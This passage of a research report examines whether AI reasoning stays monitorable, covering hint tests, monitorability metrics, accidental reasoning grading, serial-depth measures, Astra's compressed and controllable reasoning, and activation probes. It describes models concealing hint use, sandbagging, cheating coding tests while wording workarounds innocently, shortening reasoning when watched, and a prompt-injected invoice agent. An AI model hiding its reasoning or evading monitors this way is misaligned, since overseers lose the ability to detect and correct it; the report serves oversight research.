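The low rates in hint tests and the high rates in these experiments come from different situations. METR checked three clues from Anthropic's earlier tests and found that every model could use them without writing out any reasoning. Such tests therefore measure what Korbak and colleagues call propensity, a model's tendency to write out its reasoning even when it doesn't need to, while the harder clues measure necessity, its need to write out reasoning to complete the task.

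A planted instruction to change the account number is a simple hint, so the agent paying invoices could follow it without mentioning it in its reasoning. Reading this agent's reasoning is therefore less useful than reading the reasoning of an agent planning a long network intrusion, and the operator also needs a rule that checks the account.

Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview makes a similar distinction. Anthropic has "little confidence" that any leading model's reasoning text is complete and accurate, but it thinks that if Mythos Preview leaves a subject out of its reasoning, the model can't be doing much step-by-step thinking about that subject. To test whether the model was using ordinary words as a private code, Anthropic replaced its reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase. Performance did not fall, which suggests that the model relied on the meaning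 of the text rather than its exact wording.

As models improve, they need written working for fewer tasks. In Dhoot's tests, most models needed it to multiply large numbers and find the remainder, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did not. Models usually showed their working even when they could have managed without it. The rate of concealment stayed below 30% for every combination of model and type of hint. Dhoot points out that showing the working in these cases is a habit, which training against a monitor might remove.

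### OpenAI's tests of monitorability

Whether a model admits to using a hint is a narrow question. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced a broader set of 13 evaluations in 24 environments, which OpenAI has since used to compare its models, including Astra. The evaluations are of three types:

- **Intervention:** The experimenters change something in the model's surroundings, such as adding a hint, and the monitor has to detect whether the change influenced the model.
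- **Process:** The task has only a few valid solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took. In the version used by *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), it has to name the theorems the model applied.
- **Outcome property:** The experimenters can measure something about the result, such as whether the model's code cheats a test, and the monitor has to predict it.

In each case, OpenAI can give the monitor only the chain of thought, only the actions and final answer, or everything. Comparing the results shows how much monitoring ability a developer would lose if the reasoning disappeared but the actions stayed visible.

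#### How the score works

OpenAI scores monitors with a measure called g-mean². *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), which uses the same measure, gives the formula:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of cases without it that the monitor does not flag. Suppose a coding model cheats in 100 runs and works honestly in another 100. A monitor that flags 80 of the cheating runs and clears 90 of the honest ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags every run scores 1 × 0 = 0. One that flags runs by coin toss scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so a low score above zero can be no better than guessing.

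Intervention tests need to correct for how often a model would give the hinted answer without the hint. If it chooses that answer 20% of the time without the hint and 60% with it, the hint accounts for only 40 of the 60 percentage points, or two thirds of the answers in the second case. OpenAI's calculation makes this correction and leaves out questions where the hint did not raise the rate of the hinted answer.

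A high score also doesn't guarantee that a monitor is practical. METR's detector would score 0.96 on this measure (0.993 × 0.962). If 10 runs in 10,000 involved misconduct, it would probably catch all 10, but it would also flag about 380 runs without misconduct. Korbak and colleagues point out that false alarms may be tolerable when the operator can easily have the model try again. False alarms would be much harder to accept if a person had to investigate each one.

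#### How much reading the reasoning adds

OpenAI reports that in almost every setting it studied, monitoring a model's chain of thought was substantially more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. The monitor's performance also improved faster with more thinking time when it could see the reasoning. OpenAI judged most leading reasoning models "fairly monitorable", but found some weaknesses. Scores were very low on Scruples, which tests whether a model's reasoning reveals that it is trying to please the user. This is consistent with Young's result for social pressure.

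Gema and colleagues found a much smaller advantage from reading the reasoning. They tested how well monitors could detect answers that a model had tailored to the user's views. A monitor's score was the probability that it rated a tailored answer as more suspicious than an untailored one, so guessing would score 0.5. With access to everything, GPT-5.6-Luna scored between 0.71 and 0.73. Compared with seeing the answer alone, seeing the reasoning too raised its score by only 0.01 to 0.02 when the evidence was in the user's message, and by no detectable amount when the evidence came from a tool. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker monitor, gained 0.02 to 0.03 in every condition.

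The difference probably comes from the tasks. Political tailoring is often visible in the answer itself, and the models' reasoning frequently omitted the decision to tailor. A chain of thought should add more when two innocent-looking actions could have very different motives. The value of a readable step therefore depends on the type of misconduct, and an operator would need to test it on the type they are worried about.

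#### The effect of longer reasoning

Models that thought for longer were generally easier to monitor in OpenAI's tests. Developers can therefore choose between a large model that thinks briefly and a smaller one that thinks for longer. OpenAI found that the smaller model could come close to the larger one's ability while being easier to monitor, but needed more computation. It calls this extra computation a "monitorability tax". OpenAI trained each model in that experiment only once, so some of the differences between sizes may be due to chance.

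OpenAI also obtained more reasoning by asking the model a follow-up question afterwards, such as whether it had used the hint, and letting the monitor read the chain of thought that led to the reply. This helped most when the original reasoning was short. The reply alone was less useful, which suggests that the models disclosed more in their chain of thought than in what they told the user.

Longer reasoning doesn't help every model. In Gema and colleagues' test, raising GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning effort from medium to high reduced unstated tailoring by 5 to 12 percentage points. DeepSeek V4 Pro showed no clear change, and Inkling, from Thinking Machines Lab, improved in only one of four conditions. Young found no consistent relationship between a model's typical reasoning length and its faithfulness. OLMo-3-7B-Think wrote the most but ranked tenth of 12 models for faithfulness. GPT-OSS-120B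 ranked second, although it wrote almost the least.

### Training that teaches models to leave things out

A developer can lose the information in a chain of thought without changing the architecture. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) showed that a model rewarded for reasoning that looks well behaved may learn to misbehave without revealing it in its reasoning. NVIDIA found a milder version of the problem. When it rewarded its driving model for good explanations, the explanations matched the car's behaviour less often.

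Rewarding only the final answer doesn't always ensure that a model's written reasoning shows what it relied on. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) trained a model with ordinary reinforcement learning on arithmetic problems that came with hints. The hints were usually reliable, so the model learned to follow them even when they were wrong, and it seldom mentioned them. Four changes to the training method each made the model mention the hints much more often. They also made its answers depend more on what it had written and less directly on the prompt.

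Results from large models are more reassuring so far. OpenAI tracked two major reinforcement learning runs and found that monitorability rose early on and then changed little. One test showed an apparent late decline in detecting sandbagging (deliberately doing badly), which *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces to a flaw in the measurement. By that stage the model had largely stopped sandbagging, and the score counted ordinary mistakes as hidden misconduct. The paper's corrected method uses some of the model's attempts to select questions where the intervention has a clear effect, and different attempts to calculate the score. Under this method, the late results are too unreliable to report.

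#### Accidental grading at Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies try to avoid rewarding reasoning for how it looks, and both have done it by accident. Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that a technical error gave the code that assigns rewards access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The affected episodes involved computer use, office work, and some science and engineering tasks. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

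Anthropic doesn't know how much this error changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thinks it may have made the model better at keeping secrets. In a test where the model has to complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing, it succeeded in about 3.8% of runs with long chains of thought, compared with roughly zero for earlier models. That rate is still low, and other improvements in the model could explain the increase.

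In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026), Redwood Research noted that an earlier, much smaller error had also exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning. It argued that checking 100 random examples of what the reward code received would probably have caught the larger error. An error affecting 8% of episodes, as the larger one did, would almost certainly appear in a sample of that size. The same check would have had at most a 1% chance of finding the smaller error, which affected fewer than one episode in 10,000. For broader coverage, Redwood suggested altering the reasoning in many recorded episodes and checking whether the reward changed.

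In its post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a new automated scan had found accidental grading in the training of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking but not GPT-5.5. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability but said it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (2026) mostly agreed. OpenAI had shown that seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the grader's scores, and that the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant. The reviewer wrote that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused.

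The remaining concern is that training could suppress statements the model rarely makes. The grader that could see the reasoning handled about 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training attempts. Redwood imagined that the model mentioned a wish for power in one in a thousand of those, and that the grader lowered its score each time. This would affect only about 15 attempts per million, but over a very large training run it might teach the model to stop mentioning the subject. OpenAI's evaluations would show no change, because the model would still write normally about hints, theorems and code. Redwood considered this kind of suppression unlikely, at perhaps 3%, and thought that the model's reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do something harmful. The greater loss would be early evidence that the model had such goals.

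Preventing accidental grading would not remove every pressure of this kind. Developers often train new models on text from older ones, so a habit of leaving things out can pass from old models to new ones. Training a model to give polite, harmless answers can also change how it reasons, because the same parameters produce both. Greenblatt believes that Anthropic's models put less of their thinking into words than OpenAI's do, and he suspects that this kind of spillover explains more of the difference than accidental grading does.

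## Whether architecture or growing ability makes reasoning harder to monitor

A chain of thought can also become less informative because the model can do more of the work without it. This may result from an architecture that does more computation per token or from better training of an ordinary transformer. Which cause is at work in leading models matters because developers can avoid looped architectures, but hardly any will stop making their models more capable. A decline caused by ability would therefore eventually affect every company's models.

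### Counting hidden steps

The simplest way to compare architectures is to count layers. Take a model with 60 layers that writes a readable token at the end of every forward pass. Each token resets the count, so a chain of hidden computation can't be longer than 60 layers. Other designs allow longer chains:

| How the 60-layer model runs | Longest hidden chain, in layers |
|---|---|
| One pass per readable token | 60 |
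| Two loops through the whole stack per token | 120 |
| 200 passes in a row, linked by unread continuous thoughts | 12,000 |

Layers are a crude unit, because developers can disagree about what counts as one, and some kinds of layer involve more sequential steps than others. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind introduced a finer measure called opaque serial depth, which Redwood Research later adapted into the formula given earlier. They treat a network as a circuit of elementary operations, such as additions and multiplications, each combining at most two numbers. The circuit's depth is the number of operations on its longest path from input to output. Operations that can happen at the same time don't add to the depth, so a wide network isn't necessarily deep.

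Adding four numbers takes two rounds, since a computer can add two pairs at once and then add the results. Adding 8,192 numbers takes 13 rounds (2¹³ = 8,192), which is why Redwood's formula contains logarithms. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate the depth of a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The first hidden layer takes 2 steps, a multiplication and then a simple function applied to the result. The second takes 4 because it also needs two rounds of addition before the function. The output takes 3 steps, a multiplication and two rounds of addition, so the total depth is 9.

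Different circuits can compute the same function, and the definition uses the shallowest:

depth of a network = minimum, over circuits that compute the same function, of the longest path in the circuit

The researchers limit the size of these circuits because a giant table listing the right output for every possible input could otherwise make a very deep network count as shallower than it is. To calculate opaque serial depth, they mark the readable points in the computation, such as tokens, and take the greatest depth between one readable point and the next.

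Finding the shallowest circuit for a large network is probably infeasible, so the published depths are upper bounds. For Google's Gemma 3 models, each at its maximum text length, they range from 4,490 steps for the 1-billion-parameter model to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter model. The largest model has 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Doubling the text length adds just 8 steps to the smallest model and 20 to the largest.

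Theory gives some reason to care about these numbers. Under widely believed conjectures, a computer can solve some problems in reasonable time that no shallow circuit can solve, including planning a series of actions whose results are uncertain. Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in a single forward pass. This is a more exact version of Korbak and colleagues' argument from necessity. But the theory describes how difficulty grows as problems get larger, so a developer can't use it to work out at what depth a model could plan a particular break-in without writing anything down.

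The measure is most useful for spotting designs whose depth grows without much limit. If a model's recurrent layers carry an unreadable state from each token to the next, the longest hidden path grows with the length of the text. If an agent keeps a permanent memory in unreadable numbers, the path has no upper limit, because any amount of earlier hidden computation could have gone into what the agent stored.

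### DiffusionGemma and the choice of readable points

Someone has to decide which points in a computation are readable, and the result depends heavily on that decision. To judge whether a point is readable, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether a person or monitor can answer questions about the model's reasoning from that point alone. They also suggest looking at what training rewarded there, since a step trained to imitate human writing is more likely to mean what it appears to mean.

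Google's DiffusionGemma, a model released in 2026, generates text by revising a whole block of tokens in a series of passes instead of writing one token after another. It starts with a block of random tokens, called a canvas. In each pass, it keeps the tokens it predicts with high confidence and randomises the rest. It makes up to 48 passes per canvas, though usually 12 to 16. Between passes, it carries forward the current tokens and, for each position, a list of numbers that blends the candidate tokens. A later word in the canvas can influence an earlier one, and the model can replace a word without leaving any trace of the change in the finished text.

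Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, calculated its depth under both assumptions. If nobody can read what passes between the steps, the bound is 608,016, which is 28.6 times the figure of 21,235 for the comparable Gemma 4 model. If the intermediate results are readable, the bound falls to 23,571, or 1.1 times that of Gemma 4. (The higher figure assumes all 48 passes, so typical use would give about a third of it.)

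To see which assumption fits better, Engels and colleagues tested whether the blended numbers carry anything that the tokens, which are already readable, can't express. They limited each blend to the model's eight most probable tokens, or to those with a probability above 3%. In both cases the model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science. They also examined the surviving tokens on 800 ordinary user prompts. With the probability limit, most were guesses at the word that finally appeared in that position, at a word nearby, or at something similar in meaning. With the eight-token limit, many made no sense, because the limit keeps eight tokens even when nearly all the probability is on one.

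On a version of OpenAI's monitorability tests, DiffusionGemma was about as easy to monitor as Gemma 4, although the depth figure alone would have suggested a much greater loss. Engels and colleagues warn against assuming the same of future models. DiffusionGemma's design pushes the blended numbers towards real words, and a different design, or a lot of reinforcement learning that rewards only results, might remove that tendency. They also found it harder than in an ordinary model to work out how DiffusionGemma got from one intermediate state to the next, even though each state is readable.

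The upper bounds from these calculations may be looser for some architectures than for others. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect mixture-of-experts models to have less depth than dense ones, but the bound is 21,235 for the mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4 and only 13,750 for the larger dense version. Comparing two versions of the same architecture is therefore safer than ranking different architectures.

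### Redwood's stricter standard

Redwood Research proposed a stricter definition of a readable step in a paper that grew out of its blog post of 10 September 2026. It wanted a rule that people could apply before training starts, based on the architecture, the training recipe and how the developer intends to run the model. A step counts only if the model first learned to produce that kind of output by imitating material that people understand, such as text, code or images. The output must consist of tokens that got their meanings from that imitation. The developer must also not have changed the model so that it treats the tokens as a code for some other kind of data. Redwood calls the resulting figure NLS depth, short for "natural-language-rooted node-separated".

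These conditions exclude Coconut's continuous thoughts and the hidden channel in the full-bandwidth transformer. They also exclude designs that add several tokens together and feed the mixture back into the model. Read literally, that would include DiffusionGemma's blends, even when limited to eight tokens. DiffusionGemma would then keep its very high figure although it is about as easy to monitor as Gemma 4. A rule that anyone can apply in advance will sometimes be less accurate than an experiment on the finished model.

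The rule can also err in the other direction. It ignores ordinary training after the first stage, so reinforcement learning could make a model's reasoning illegible without changing its NLS depth. Redwood accepts this because it wants the figure to distinguish current models from much deeper designs, and it recommends using the figure alongside direct tests of monitorability. Across models with public weights, Redwood found that NLS depth closely follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. If leading models have become much harder to monitor over the same period, depth is probably not the only reason.

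### The report about Astra and OpenAI's reply

The dispute over OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra began with The Information's report that the model used recurrent depth. Marcus was responding to the report by 2 September 2026. The report was more cautious than many of the reactions. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra is hard to monitor*, quotes the statement that the limitation wasn't necessarily a significant issue with Astra. People inside OpenAI and elsewhere were concerned about what would happen if developers took the technique much further.

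Pachocki replied about four hours later that the depth of OpenAI's current leading models was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki and his co-authors had asked developers to measure and report monitorability in the 2025 joint paper. His reply calmed some critics. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had called the report "Very bad if true" but afterwards described the change as a minor increase in opaque serial depth.

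The statement rules out the third row of the table above, but it is consistent with more than one architecture. If GPT-4 had 60 layers (a purely illustrative number), a model twice as deep could have 120 ordinary layers or 60 layers that run twice. OpenAI measures Astra's monitorability against GPT-5.6 Sol, not GPT-4, and Pachocki didn't say how the depths of Astra and Sol compare. If Sol had half of GPT-4's depth and Astra had double, both would fit his description, and Astra would be four times as deep as Sol.

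Pachocki also said that monitoring was getting harder for reasons that did not depend on architecture. A few days later, Pachocki wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that OpenAI's ability to rely on monitoring was "progressively diminishing".

### Astra's shorter reasoning

The system card for Astra gives the measurements behind this. OpenAI used the evaluations described in the previous section, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor, and compared what the monitor could infer from three kinds of access:

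| What the monitor could see | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most reasoning lengths, with a smaller gap when the reasoning was long |
| Actions and final output only | Higher |
| Everything | Generally lower |

The bottom row matters most in practice because OpenAI's monitoring of Astra uses both the reasoning and the actions. The higher scores in the middle row only partly reflect real improvement. In two of the tests, Astra's final answers did mention the planted influence more often, but in others, the score was higher because the monitor made mistakes about GPT-5.6 Sol or because Astra was worse at concealing something.

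Most of the decline came from Astra writing less. At the medium effort setting, its chains of thought were much shorter than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and more of them were empty or nearly so. Comparing chains of equal length largely removed the gap between the models on three tests, at least for longer chains, but the gap remained on two others. In one of those two, about health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave a medical case for the answer that looked independent of that opinion, so a monitor reading it would have no reason to object.

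Wording also made a difference. On coding tasks that a model can complete only by cheating, GPT-5.6 Sol tended to write openly that it was getting around a restriction, while Astra more often described the same workaround as an ordinary way to organise the code. OpenAI sees signs of more motivated reasoning in this, but not clear evidence of deliberate concealment.

An operator can recover some of what a monitor loses by setting Astra to think for longer, but this costs more. Prompting Astra to be easier to monitor doesn't seem to work, since the monitor caught no more of the cheating when OpenAI tried this on the coding tasks.

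Losing readable reasoning matters less for some risks than for others. OpenAI's tests suggest that highly destructive actions usually look bad enough for a monitor to catch them without seeing the model's reasoning. Sandbagging is much harder to detect from actions alone, because a model that deliberately fails a test produces the same wrong answers as one that can't pass it.

### Control over the written reasoning

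A model that can change its chain of thought (CoT) on request might also change it to evade a monitor. In March 2026, OpenAI introduced CoT-Control, a test of this ability to follow instructions about reasoning, known as CoT controllability. The test pairs more than 13,000 problems from existing benchmarks with an instruction such as to avoid certain words or use only lower-case letters in the reasoning. Leading reasoning models at the time could rarely comply.

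Long chains of thought are harder to control than short ones, so a model that writes less will score higher for that reason alone. OpenAI therefore compared chains of similar length. Among those between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. The increase appeared in all three question sets that OpenAI reported and for all eight kinds of instruction. UK AISI found a similar change in its own test, where Astra complied in 93% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 48%.

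In one example, OpenAI asked models which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told them to think about anything else. In their reasoning, the two older models discussed the odd instruction and then named a candidate. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, and still gave the right answer. The question only requires the model to recall a fact. The example therefore shows that Astra can fill its reasoning with irrelevant text when it doesn't need to work out the answer there.

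When OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection, Astra succeeded more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it apparently couldn't hide reasoning that it needed to write down to complete a task. Even without such an instruction, Astra sometimes wrote much less when it learned that a monitor would read its reasoning. OpenAI concludes that the danger may be largely limited to harmful tasks that a model can do without a chain of thought.

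Mowshowitz thinks this is too comforting. A model might need written notes to carry out a harmful plan and still write nothing incriminating in them. He compares the model to a revolutionary who can't write down his aims because he knows the secret police will read his notebook, but who still finds it useful to note the train timetable. Similarly, an agent planning to misuse a company's payment system could write out the approval rules and the times of the daily transfers, which an honest agent would also need. The objection is good for tasks where the honest and harmful versions require the same working, but weaker for mathematics or a long technical attack, where the working reveals what the model is trying to do.

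UK AISI also found that Astra's reasoning was more compressed than its predecessors' and had more phrases whose meaning was unclear, although the testers could generally follow it. They had early evidence that it became harder to read in the later turns of a long task. Outside users see summaries of Astra's reasoning, and up to 80% of these were missing on long simulated hacking tasks, which was an obstacle for the testers unrelated to the model's architecture or ability.

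### How much Astra can do without writing

OpenAI found that Astra could complete a much larger set of tasks than earlier models when prevented from reasoning in text. UK AISI measured this ability with a no-CoT time horizon, which estimates how long a strong student would need for competition mathematics problems that the model gets right half the time with no written working. Astra's horizon was 30.9 minutes, more than eight times GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.6 minutes.

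The minutes describe how hard the problems are for people; Astra answers in a single forward pass. Competition mathematics may also be a poor guide to what a model can do silently in a company's network, where it has to react to what it finds. UK AISI warned that Astra's result may be inflated because the problems or their solutions may have been in its training data, which would let it recall answers instead of working them out. The institute had limited time for testing, did not test whether Astra evaded monitors, and made no claim about the model's overall monitorability.

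In December 2026, UK AISI published a later estimate of about 40 minutes for GPT-6 Astra, compared with no more than 6 for earlier models, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026). The earlier estimate of 31 minutes was for the same model, so the increase reflects a change in the measurement, not a better model. Both estimates are far above those for earlier models, and contamination would have to explain most of the difference for Astra to be comparable to them.

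No-CoT capability and controllability are most worrying together. A model with little control over its text might solve a problem internally and still write out the reasoning. A model that controls its text well but can do little internally still has to write its working down somewhere. The agent that pays invoices needs little of either ability to follow a planted instruction unnoticed. As both abilities grow, the same problem extends to tasks that used to require visible planning.

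### OpenAI's study of causes

OpenAI returned to the question on 10 November 2026, in the study of these two proxies mentioned earlier, which lists Pachocki among its advisers. The four parts of a model's development that it examined affect the proxies differently:

| Part of development | Effect that OpenAI reports | How this could weaken monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Lower perplexity improves no-CoT capability | The model needs to write less |
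| Architecture | Some changes improve no-CoT capability | The model needs to write less |
| Reinforcement learning | Can increase controllability | The model can choose what to write |
| Model-generated training data | Can increase controllability | The model can choose what to write |

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a huge collection of text. Perplexity measures how well it does this:

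perplexity = e^(average loss per token)

A model with a perplexity of 7 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. Developers work hard to reduce perplexity because doing so tends to improve almost everything else a model does.

Better prediction probably helps a model reason silently because human writers skip steps. A textbook may go straight from an equation to its solution, and a model can predict the solution only by doing the missing algebra internally. Training to reduce perplexity further would then reward the model for doing more of this work in one pass.

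draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence for the same link. The post finds a strong correlation between the perplexity of base models, as they are after pretraining, and what the finished models can do without a chain of thought. It adds that architectural improvements such as looping can increase this ability further. A correlation across successive models is suggestive at best, because newer models differ from older ones in many other ways. But together with OpenAI's result, it makes pretraining a plausible cause of at least part of Astra's improvement.

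The last two rows of the table concern a different problem. A company could keep its architecture and pretraining unchanged and still produce a model with more control over what it writes. OpenAI had expected reinforcement learning to reduce that control. Its March study had found that controllability fell with more training after pretraining and with longer reasoning.

### Does ability explain the decline?

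OpenAI attributes most of the drop in Astra's monitorability to greater ability. Korbak, who worked there at the time, also credited a jump in intelligence and said that neither architecture nor direct pressure on the reasoning was responsible. The main evidence is a correlation across a few generations of OpenAI's models, in which those that could do more without writing also had more control over what they wrote. OpenAI was fairly confident that it had not graded Astra's reasoning to any significant degree, and quite confident that architectural changes had not caused the increase in control.

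Mowshowitz accepts that ability explains much of the decline, but thinks the decline is too large for that to be the only cause. He calls the rest "dark matter". He would prefer OpenAI to be wrong, because a company can correct a mistake in its training, whereas a decline caused by intelligence itself would continue with every better model. If OpenAI is right, he doubts that chain-of-thought monitoring would survive another year without some way to improve it.

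Judging by Astra's general ability, he would have expected a time horizon of 5 to 9 minutes, but UK AISI found about 31. The expected figure is one writer's extrapolation from a short series of models, and contamination could explain some of the gap. It is also hard to predict a time horizon from general ability when silent reasoning is part of that ability.

His argument from reinforcement learning is stronger. Controllability fell during reinforcement learning in earlier models but rose in Astra. More intelligence doesn't obviously explain why the direction changed. It seems more likely that OpenAI changed something else, such as the training tasks, the data or the model it started from. The November study gives this some support, since it found that both reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase controllability.

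Ability alone also doesn't easily explain why some models have more control over their reasoning than others. Mowshowitz notes that Claude models used to have far more control than OpenAI's did, possibly because Anthropic had accidentally graded Claude's reasoning. On one version of the test, Claude Mythos Preview had more control than the later Mythos 5.1.

Mowshowitz also thinks Astra's scores fell mainly on tests where its reasoning could be held against it, such as those involving destructive actions, and he suspects that the model is guarding what it writes. OpenAI's comparison at equal lengths only partly fits this. The gap persisted for destructive actions but largely closed on a test that gives the model a forbidden side task, where a model would have as much reason to be guarded.

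OpenAI's own account also includes a cause other than growing intelligence. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Pachocki gives three reasons why reasoning has become harder to monitor. Models have become better at reasoning about their own reasoning, and better pretraining has made them smarter without written steps. He also writes that models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, so some of the training pressure on the messages may also affect the private reasoning. That is an effect of training, similar to the spillover Greenblatt suspects at Anthropic, and a developer might be able to reduce it.

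#### Why the two causes are hard to separate

OpenAI's system card rules out architecture as a cause of the increase in controllability. It leaves open whether recurrent depth affected what Astra can do without writing, and the November study found that some architectural changes do improve this ability. OpenAI also reports that this ability and controllability rise together. If recurrent depth improves what a model can do without writing, and that ability makes it easier for the model to control its text, recurrent depth could affect controllability indirectly.

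Architecture can also improve a model's ability during pretraining. In the *SMELT* experiments described earlier, running the middle layers twice reduced the loss from 1.945 to 1.926 with the same compute, which lowers perplexity from about 6.99 to 6.86. The change is small, but a developer would see it as a gain in ability, and it would be equally accurate to call it an effect of the architecture.

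A controlled experiment could partly separate the effects of architecture and ability. OpenAI could train two models on the same data, one with loops and one without, and stop each when it reached the same perplexity. Any remaining difference in no-CoT capability would come from the architecture rather than better prediction. OpenAI could then give both models the same reinforcement learning and track how controllability changed. Small models would be a reasonable start, although they might have too little control over their reasoning for the reinforcement learning stage to show anything.

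On present evidence, recurrent depth is probably a minor cause of Astra's decline. Pachocki's figure is consistent with only a modest increase in depth, and many of the changes, such as the softer wording and the control over style, would not be expected from extra depth alone. Ability probably matters more, mainly through pretraining. The reversal during reinforcement learning is still unexplained, and it is the part that OpenAI has the best chance of undoing.

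### Declines at other companies

If looping were the main cause, models without it should have stayed as easy to monitor as before. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports on UK AISI's pre-release tests of leading models, which found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute expected when it published *Loss of Oversight* in May. According to 凤凰网, Google DeepMind has acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than the company's earlier models. Recent models in general were better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

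A decline at several companies suggests a shared cause, such as better pretraining or more model-generated data, rather than one company's choice of architecture. This isn't conclusive, because Google and Anthropic don't publish their models' full designs, and either could also be using some form of recurrence. UK AISI's finding about omitted content comes from tests that explicitly instructed the model to leave something out, so it doesn't show how often models do this in ordinary use.

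The tests are becoming harder to trust. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, and Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it. A model that behaves differently when it expects a reader could seem more or less monitorable in a test than in ordinary work. Astra, for example, wrote shorter reasoning when it knew about a monitor, which would make it seem less monitorable in a test.

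Developers may be able to counter part of the decline. Bakker and Anwar's extra training stage, which rewards reasoning that is informative about the model's output, also helped models whose reasoning nobody had deliberately degraded. Monitors became better at predicting unsafe responses from the reasoning, and the reasoning became more relevant to the final answer. Such training could strengthen a capable model's habit of writing down what it is doing, but the model would still be able to do the same work without writing it down, so a monitor would still depend on that habit.

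## Whether internal states can be inspected instead

A model that writes less still computes internal numbers, called activations, which its developer can copy as the model runs. The definition of monitorability in AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) is broad enough to cover these, since it includes "other available evidence" alongside a system's actions and outputs. If people could learn as much from activations as from written reasoning, removing the text would not remove oversight. The two main tools are probes, which are small classifiers that each detect one property, and verbalisers, which translate activations into text.

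### How a probe works

Suppose a company wants to know when its invoice agent is obeying a web page instead of its user. It collects runs of both kinds and labels them, then puts each run through the model again and saves the activations at one layer, often near the middle. This gives a list of numbers (x₁, x₂ and so on) for every token. Training finds a weight for each position in the list, so that the weighted sum tends to be high for hijacked runs and low for honest ones. The simplest probe averages this sum over all the tokens:

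score = average over tokens of (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …) + b

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score))

Suppose a token has three activations, 2, −1 and 0.5, and a probe has weights 1.5, 0.5 and −2 and a bias b of −0.5. The weighted sum is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5. Adding b gives a score of 1, which corresponds to a probability of 73%. Real models have thousands of activations per layer, but this calculation still takes far less computation than running the model. The company sets a threshold using examples it kept out of training, and the system can then stop any payment when the score is above that threshold.

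A probe learns whatever separates the two sets of examples, which may not be what the company intended. If every hijacked run in the data involved a foreign supplier, the probe might detect foreign suppliers. Henry (2026), who builds probes, mentions a similar real case in the blog post *Unread, Not Unreadable*. In 2021, researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to encode one simple concept, but the pattern disappeared on a different dataset.

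### How a verbaliser works

The simplest verbaliser, the logit lens, takes activations from an earlier layer, applies the model's final prediction step to them, and lists the most probable words. Billa found Ultravox's hidden transcript using a similar method. But the logit lens produces isolated words, so people have to guess how they fit together.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from Anthropic for turning a model's activations into whole paragraphs of text. It uses three copies of a model. The first is the model under study and stays unchanged. The second receives the first copy's activations for one token and writes a description of them. The third tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the second copy for descriptions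 that lead to closer reconstructions, and the third is trained at the same time. The method doesn't need people to label what the activations mean, which is useful because nobody knows what a model is thinking when it doesn't write it down.

The researchers measure success by how much of the variation in the activations survives the round trip:

share recovered = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction ÷ average squared error of always guessing the mean)

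Perfect reconstruction would score 1, and always guessing the mean would score 0. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This training rewards accurate reconstruction, whether or not the descriptions are true or even readable, so the two trained copies could in principle develop a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first trained them on ordinary summaries of text. When the researchers later paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled them and translated them into French, the score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the plain meaning of the words.

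False statements are a bigger problem. The descriptions often include names or quotations that don't appear in the text the model was reading. These errors were about as common at the end of training as at the start. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more reliable than claims that don't.

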